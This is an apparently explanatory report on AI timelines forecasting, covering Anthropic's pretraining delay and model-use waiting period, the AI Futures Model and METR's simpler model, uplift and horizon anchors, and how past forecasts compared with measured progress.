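Physical limits could also slow compute growth. OpenAI's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply for only a few years, and larger purchases take longer to arrange. A developer can rent a small cluster within days, but Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year.

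### Anthropic's six-week delay

Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the disclosure, which describes six weeks as "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

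When the AI Futures Project ran the six-week delay through its model, the median effect was to postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this estimate slightly too low. The result does not contradict Amodei, who was writing about Anthropic's position in a race, because a six-week delay can lose a company its lead even if it barely changes when the technology arrives.

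AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-week pause delays all later progress by six weeks. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and the company catches up with it once training restarts. A delay of two or three days is close to the second model and results from three assumptions.

Research continues when a company delays a training run. Anthropic postponed one large run but did not stop its experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe such a run as the last step of a long and expensive exploration. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of R&D compute. Algorithms therefore keep improving during the delay, and the company can use chips reserved for the run for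 experiments.

A delay to one run also doesn't change how many chips the company will have in January or a year later. The AI Futures Project's model uses a fixed projection of compute growth, about 180% a year according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026).

The remaining assumption is that training compute can be treated as a running total, with the whole total multiplied by current algorithmic efficiency. Skipping six weeks of training removes a fixed number of operations, which become a smaller share of the total as it grows.

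As a simplified calculation, suppose the running total of training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and all training stops for six weeks. When training resumes, the total is 17% lower than it would have been, which puts effective compute about 25 days behind. The lag shrinks to 13 days six months after the pause began, less than 6 days after a year, and about 2.5 days after eighteen months. Almost any short training pause will therefore look negligible in a model built this way if the milestone being forecast is a year or more away.

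In practice, training happens in separate runs, and a company that starts a new model from scratch can't carry over the computation it used for the last one. A run that begins six weeks late therefore ends six weeks late unless the company uses more chips. If the new model would have been much better at research, the company also loses six weeks of its help. Pretraining may matter more now than it did recently, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph in which pretraining results improve much faster over the past year or so.

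Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a longer limit that Pachocki proposed on the basis of that graph in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think existing pretrained models might be good enough to become a Superhuman AI Researcher through further training alone. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the limit without using them in pretraining, and could catch up very quickly once it ended. They still favour the limit because even a temporary delay gives more time.

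A six-week gap in training does not represent all the steps Anthropic took. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This could slow progress for longer than the training delay.

### Why a two-week wait has a larger effect

Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. In the AI Futures Project's model, continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is a third as long as the training delay but has several times the effect, because it applies to every new model and directly slows the feedback from new models into research.

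The delay can exceed the wait because delays accumulate. If a new AI model starts helping researchers two weeks late, the next model also arrives late and then has its own two-week wait. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

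For a longer slowdown, Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing AI research to use only models trained at least nine months earlier. They also describe a full pause in which companies would spend all their compute on serving customers. Unlike Anthropic's delay, this pause would stop experiments as well as training, though people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

These simulations also face the Lucas critique, because companies may behave differently once a rule exists. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid much of the delay by improving its models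 in steps too small to trigger the wait.

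## The AI Futures Model and its simpler relatives

The estimated effects of training delays and waiting periods come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It combines the two kinds of forecast, using the trend in measured horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and a structured model of compute and research to calculate when a company will have that much. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI set their thresholds by comparison with the human brain, but the AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence.

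### From horizons to a compute threshold

METR plots horizons against release dates, so the forecasters first have to change the horizontal axis. They do it in four steps.

1. They simulate how effective compute grows when human researchers work without AI, which assigns an amount of effective compute to every date.
2. They replace release dates with those amounts, which gives a trend of horizon against effective compute.
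3. They extend this trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs, and read off the effective compute at that point.
4. They run the full simulation, including AI's help with research, to find when effective compute gets that high.

In this version of the trend, a slowdown in chip purchases delays the Automated Coder and faster research brings it forward. A trend plotted against the date can't show either effect. One reader of the forecast objected that the date may still be the better axis, because historical improvement in computer chips tracks the date slightly more closely than it tracks cumulative investment. But Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared 62 technologies across industries and found that costs followed cumulative production slightly better than they followed the date. The difference was small because production usually grew exponentially, as AI's inputs have.

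### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The forecasters set this curve so that it matches their estimate of how much AI helps engineers today and reaches 100% at the threshold from step 3.

Engineers and AI divide the tasks between them, and the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the total output. Adding workers also brings diminishing returns. In the model, four times as much coding labour only about doubles the speed of coding.

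Faster coding helps research only if the company has the chips to run more experiments. If N is the speed of coding and K is experiment compute, both relative to today, the rate of experiments is

X = (a × K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a sets the weight of compute. The central value of ρ is about −0.15. Because it is negative, research on a fixed stock of chips again has a ceiling, and the forecasters are very unsure where it is. Their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the current pace.

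### Automating research taste

Once coding is fast, a company can speed up research by buying chips or by choosing better experiments. The second stage, from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, depends on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments.

The model multiplies the rate of experiments, X, by research taste, T, which is the average value of an experiment. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. AI's taste rises as a power of effective compute. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste rises slowly until AI is better than most of the staff.

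There is little evidence for these numbers. The forecasters checked the assumed spread of human taste against a survey with 12 responses. The same formula implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as a median researcher's. That figure can't be checked against people, because no one is that far above the median.

Another reader questioned whether taste is a general skill that improves with effective compute. The reader argued that researchers learn taste from experimental results, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, a company short of experiment compute would also develop taste more slowly, and the second stage could take longer than the model predicts.

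### After the Superhuman AI Researcher

Research effort feeds into the usual equation for algorithmic progress:

(dS/dt) / S = X × T × S^(−β).

In the third stage, most of the acceleration comes from T. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste. If training compute and X stay fixed, T is proportional to S^m, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Better taste alone then accelerates progress if m is greater than β. Doubling T takes 1/m doublings of S, so each doubling of taste takes

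2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. With Lifland's central values in December, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, the ratio is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer. Both values are uncertain, and better taste alone was enough for acceleration in 38% of Lifland's simulations.

Progress can still be fast in the other 62%, because the company keeps buying chips. The model's last major milestone is superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional. Superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of Lifland's simulations, and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own probabilities were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

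In August 2026, the forecasters added a delay that slows the fastest simulations. A company now has to train a model with its new algorithms before it benefits from them.

### What moves the date

The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends mostly on three guesses: how fast the horizon doubles now, what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and how much easier each successive doubling becomes. The central value for the last is 0.92, so each doubling of the horizon takes 8% fewer doublings of effective compute than the one before.

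The table shows how these guesses interact. It starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, and gives the number of months needed if effective compute keeps growing at its current rate.

| Horizon needed (working time) | Doubling in 5.5 months, no easier | Doubling in 5.5 months, 8% easier each time | Doubling in 4 months, no easier | Doubling in 4 months, 8% easier each time |
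|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 | 41 | 44 | 30 |
| 3 years | 69 | 45 | 50 | 32 |
| 125 years | 99 | 53 | 72 | 39 |

In December, Lifland's central estimate of the required time horizon was about 125 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, started with 3 years and cut this to 1 year in April because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, according to the AI Futures Project. Requiring 125 years rather than 1 delays the forecast by 9 to 12 months if doublings get easier, and by 28 to 38 months if they don't.

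In the full model, compute grows more slowly in the 2030s, which makes the longer paths longer still. One person who tried the December model on the project's website set the last parameter to 1, so that doublings never got easier, and the Automated Coder arrived in 2042. One of the developers found that a value of 0.99 gave January 2040. Keeping the usual 0.92 but starting with a much longer doubling time of 9.5 months gave almost the same date, December 2039.

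The effect is smaller with Kokotajlo's settings. Removing the 8% improvement moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months as well brought it back to 2030. In its January note, METR warned that this one parameter can move the date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

It is also unclear whether an upward bend in the horizon curve should change the forecast date for an Automated Coder. The main argument for the bend is that an AI better than any human programmer could complete tasks of any length. One commenter pointed out that this argument is about METR's scale, not about how capable an Automated Coder has to be. Suppose forecasters expect an Automated Coder to need a three-year horizon, then learn that the curve bends upward. AI will reach that horizon sooner than they thought, but a software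 engineer's work has not become any easier, so perhaps they should raise the required horizon instead of moving the date earlier.

A developer replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an Automated Coder. This reply meets the objection only if a three-year horizon means the same thing on both curves. Kokotajlo acknowledged that an exponential trend would require interpreting horizons differently, which leaves the required horizon "up in the air". Tests that change the curve but not the required horizon may therefore overstate how uncertain the date is.

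### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the developers wanted alternatives to time horizons for setting the threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The update adds coding uplift and revenue as alternatives, and calls each of the three methods an anchor. Each forecaster weights the anchors, and the model combines the results.

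The uplift anchor is based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Three numbers determine the model's automation curve: today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the effective compute at which AI can do all of them. The horizon anchor supplies the third number directly. With the uplift anchor, forecasters enter how fast uplift is growing today, and the model calculates the effective compute at which the curve reaches an Automated Coder. The developers give this anchor the most weight because they are less uncertain about the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about its horizon.

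The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, so their central estimates of its current rate were fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first developed an Automated Coder.

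Revenue is easy to measure but depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. It also tends to grow more slowly as a company gets larger. In December, the developers had tried extrapolating the combined revenue of frontier AI companies by date. Growing 4.1-fold a year from $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, in about six years. No company or industry has ever grown that fast for long enough to reach that size. Relating revenue to capability instead of the date lets the model include a slowdown in AI progress, but the forecasters still have to guess how much customers will pay for better AI.

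### An uplift forecast with three parameters

The developers also published a much simpler uplift forecast. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and U − 1 doubles every D months, the Automated Coder arrives after

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)) months.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates are U = 2, D = 5 months and U* = 20. AI's contribution must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

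The estimate of present uplift draws on widely differing evidence. A METR trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey in April was 4. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, the trial probably understated the effect, because some developers declined to take part, or withheld particular tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes time per task harder to measure. The survey probably overstates uplift, since people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

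Lifland and colleagues note that uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, which is uplift minus 1, therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Claude Mythos Preview having been ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher have the impression that growth is slower.

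The table gives the arrival date for several estimates of today's uplift, keeping the target at 20.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The forecast depends less on the target uplift. The full model puts the uplift of an Automated Coder at 32, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's forecast. Forecasting with uplift therefore removes much of the uncertainty about the target, but uncertainty about how much AI helps now and how quickly that help is growing still leaves a spread of almost three years.

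In the full model, AI also speeds up its own development, and U − 1 grows faster as the last coding tasks become automatable. The simple formula leaves out these effects, which help explain why Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple forecast.

### Do the anchors confirm each other?

Kokotajlo got roughly the same date from horizon, uplift and revenue. He found this striking because he had guessed the parameters without calculating what they implied. The developers called the agreement "somewhat encouraging" as a sign that their forecasts were robust.

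However, the three results share most of their calculation. An anchor sets only the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. All three results use the same projections of chips and staff and the same research equations, so an error in any of these would move all three dates together. The data also overlap. Anthropic's models and staff supply much of the evidence on uplift and revenue, and its models are prominent in METR's horizon data.

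The same person also chose the parameters for all three. Someone who expects an Automated Coder soon may well pick a short horizon requirement, a fast uplift trend and a low revenue target, even without checking the results. The developers acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift forecast before choosing uplift parameters. The forecasters agreed much less with each other. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The data behind the anchors therefore do not determine the date, which depends heavily on who chose the parameters.

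The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, and it makes the forecast less dependent on the flaws of METR's task suite. But it is weak evidence that the date is right. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a probability of less than 4% to the AI-driven acceleration implied by METR's findings at Anthropic. A stronger test would have different people set the parameters for each anchor, without seeing one another's answers.

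### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model very complex and built a smaller one in about 15 hours. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it with two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E½)).

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, and f is the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and σ is the usual S-shaped function. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute.

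The term 1/(1 − f) is the uplift from automation and equals the lower limit in Davidson's model. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks fast enough that they never delay the rest.

These equations don't include the time horizon. They also don't treat research taste as a separate skill, so Kwa doesn't use the model to forecast what happens after a Superhuman AI Researcher. Other simplifications deliberately make the forecast conservative: AI never fully automates the last few tasks, extra work on one task can't make up for neglecting another, and automation doesn't become easier as AI improves. Multiplying labour and compute is a simplification that makes progress faster, because research then has no ceiling if one grows while the other stays fixed.

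Kwa chose the parameter ranges by consulting other forecasting models and asking people. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start.

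The date depends heavily on β, which sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and on v, which sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The balance between labour and compute in research matters much less, because both are growing quickly.

### The same curve, different numbers

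Kwa's model and the three-parameter uplift forecast look quite different, but they have the same automation curve. Rearranging the second equation gives

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E½)^v.

Since uplift is U = 1/(1 − f), the left side equals U − 1, which is AI's contribution to uplift. This contribution is therefore a power of effective compute, so it grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, as in the uplift forecast.

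At the start of Kwa's simulations, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so U − 1 doubles every 3.2 × (1/v) months. Kwa's range for 1/v gives doubling times between 4.9 and 13.6 months, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. Kwa's milestone is also further away, because 99% automation is an uplift of 100, while Kokotajlo's milestone is an uplift of only 20.

A rough calculation with an uplift of 1.6 in January 2026 and the middle of Kwa's range for 1/v gives 7.4 doublings of 9.2 months each, ending in September 2031, about a year before the simulated median. Most of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and Kwa's 2032 therefore comes from their choice of inputs. Some difference is reasonable, since Kokotajlo's inputs describe coding and Kwa's describe all of AI research and development.

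Kwa argued that uplift can narrow the forecasts considerably. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, U − 1 rose from 0.25 to 0.6. At that growth rate, AI would reach 99% automation in late 2031, much earlier than the AI Futures Model's latest dates. But the 37.5% came from an uplift of 1.6 on the project's website, and one of the model's developers replied that this figure was out of date and should have been 1.8. With 1.8, the same calculation gives early 2030. Changing the uplift by 0.2 therefore moves the date by more than a year and a half, and nobody had measured uplift well. This supports the developer's doubt that uplift gives much narrower ranges than horizons do.

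### What the extra detail adds

METR concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In the simpler model, only a combination of slow automation and steeply diminishing returns delays 99% automation past 2036.

This comparison tests the equations more than the inputs, because Kwa took parameter ranges partly from other models and the compute projection after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. If compute grew more slowly than projected, both forecasts would be wrong in the same direction. The developer who corrected the uplift figure thought the simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that an all-things-considered forecast should be less certain.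 The simpler model also never reaches full automation, so the prediction about a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on a further judgement about the remaining tasks.

The value of the added detail depends on the question. The time horizon adds a parameter that the data barely constrain, yet it can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder by two decades. Research taste is more useful, because without it the model couldn't cover what happens after a Superhuman AI Researcher. Separating training compute from experiment compute is necessary to study pauses. Kwa's equations have a single quantity for compute, so they can't distinguish a company that postpones a training run from one that also stops its experiments.

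Kwa would have liked to test the simpler model on data from before 2026, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that the earlier data show hardly any of the effect the model is meant to predict.

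## How the forecasts have compared with events

Neither the Automated Coder nor the Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived by early December 2026, so the most important predictions, their arrival dates, cannot yet be scored. Intermediate predictions can be checked, such as how long the time horizon would be by a certain month or how fast effective compute would grow. Most of these underestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* overestimated it on most measures, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is now speeding up research more than even that scenario predicted.

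### The horizon trend

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would have doubled three times from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, reaching about 8 hours by November 2026. According to Faisal, the actual figure was about 40 hours, or a working week. The seven-month trend would not have reached 40 hours until about March 2028.

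The faster trends that METR and others measured in early 2026 were much more accurate. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025 and projects it one year forward.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, newer task suite | 35 hours |
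| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | *METR Time Horizons* | 50 hours |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, newer task suite | 88 hours |
| – | Measured | about 40 hours |

Extrapolating a straight line worked well over this year, but the forecaster had to choose which years to fit it to. The close match in the two best rows is also partly luck, because METR changed its tasks again before the November measurement and the figure of one working week is imprecise.

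In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. METR then estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

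So far, the original forecast looks better than the revision. The measured horizon of 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, 0.7 doublings above its median, but 1.3 doublings below the revision's 100 hours. At the current pace, the horizon would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December. The rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in November implies a doubling time of 5.2 months, slower than the trend METR reports. Opus 4.6's score may have been too high, as new records often are. Cotra had warned that the estimate was noisy, and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure horizons at the end of the year.

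### Biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model

The early structured models made a larger error in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives median dates of 2053 for Cotra's biological anchors and 2043 for Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Human-level AI has not arrived, so these dates can only be compared with newer forecasts, but the models' inputs can be checked against data.

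In 2025, John Crox compared the forecasts from Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data and projections. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's figure was 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but they didn't account for companies training their largest models for longer.

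Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models had algorithmic efficiency growing 30% a year, whereas Epoch estimates that it triples each year. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing about 70% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow problems with clear benchmarks than they would on transformative AI.

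Even without that adjustment, the estimate would have been well below threefold. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 system had become an easy task. Cotra had written that, of the model's main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. The guesses about the human brain mattered less, since Cotra's forecast barely changes when all the anchors are removed except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning from tasks that take hours to days. But Epoch's threefold rate is also uncertain, because retraining studies suggest that much of the measured gain came from using more compute.

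Cotra had also given less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the model for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range for each input would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on the input Cotra had studied least.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

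A scenario that gives dates for many details can be scored long before its main event. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction in *AI 2027*. At a pace of 50%, a change that takes six months in the scenario would take a year.

In February 2026, they estimated an overall pace of about 65%. Individual results varied widely:

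- On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- The 80% time horizon moved at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve that the authors had drawn by mistake.

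The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%. Some of that increase may come from a change in what they counted, because the August grading left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where reality had been furthest behind. They thought the qualitative predictions about coding automation in the early 2026 section had held up well. They considered the next section more of a miss, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort as the scenario described.

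In *AI 2027*, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 75% it would begin after 28 months, in August 2027. Both dates depend on events continuing to follow the scenario at a constant fraction of its pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the February estimate to mid-2028.

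The title of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes its main forecast look more definite than it was. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

### A year of revised dates

The AI Futures Project's new model, released in December 2025, predicted a date for full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models did. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to expecting less help from AI before full coding automation. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier three times in eleven months.

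| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (Automated Coder) | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 (Automated Coder) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 (Automated Coder) | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the final revision is larger than it looks. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

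The April revision mostly reflected faster growth in time horizons. AI Futures Project also cited the spread of coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, whose annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The August revision was smaller and followed the introduction of the uplift and revenue methods.

Forecasters who use all the evidence they have should not revise in a predictable direction, so several revisions in the same direction can mean that they are reacting too slowly. Three revisions are too few to show this, particularly because the dates had moved later during 2025. The forecasters had also been very uncertain. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

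### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision was mainly a response to METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

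METR's estimate of about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 and 3 times both plausible, is for well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newer rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Because the index's zero and unit are arbitrary, the ratio of the rates is more meaningful than either rate alone.

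METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, because other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR was allowed to disclose when redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published index scores support the claim that progress sped up, but the reasons for attributing 80% of it to AI are mostly hidden.

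The finding is also relevant to Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI research plausibly explains the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

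### Did the trend really bend?

The AECI results depend on which models the analyst includes and which trend lines they fit. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, by 5.8 points according to Anthropic's analysis, while the later but less capable Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. Mythos may have been a one-time jump, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support that explanation, but that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR also included, rule it out.

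A jump and a change of slope could both have happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with several other lines, and the table compares two of them with METR's estimates.

| Reading of the scores | New rate compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| A jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |
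| METR's estimate using all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

If the old rate was 15 points a year, METR's main estimate implies a gain of about 29 points over the next year. The gain would be 25 points if part of the recent rise was a one-time jump, and 15 if all of it was. METR suggested two possible reasons why the ratio was lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

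dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The post also lists reasons for caution about the cause. Anthropic has been hiring, and 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report named this as a major factor. One Anthropic researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which the company redacted. The scores are also noisy enough that the apparent bend could be partly chance.

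All the alternative estimates in the table show some acceleration, so the evidence is stronger for a speed-up than for a doubling. The evidence is weaker for messy work, because the measure covers well-specified tasks at one company. Naam also argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research are much shorter than benchmark trends imply.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

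If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps.

1. If training compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
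2. If research labour and experiment compute matter equally and are simply multiplied, research output rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which is close, though such self-reports probably run high.

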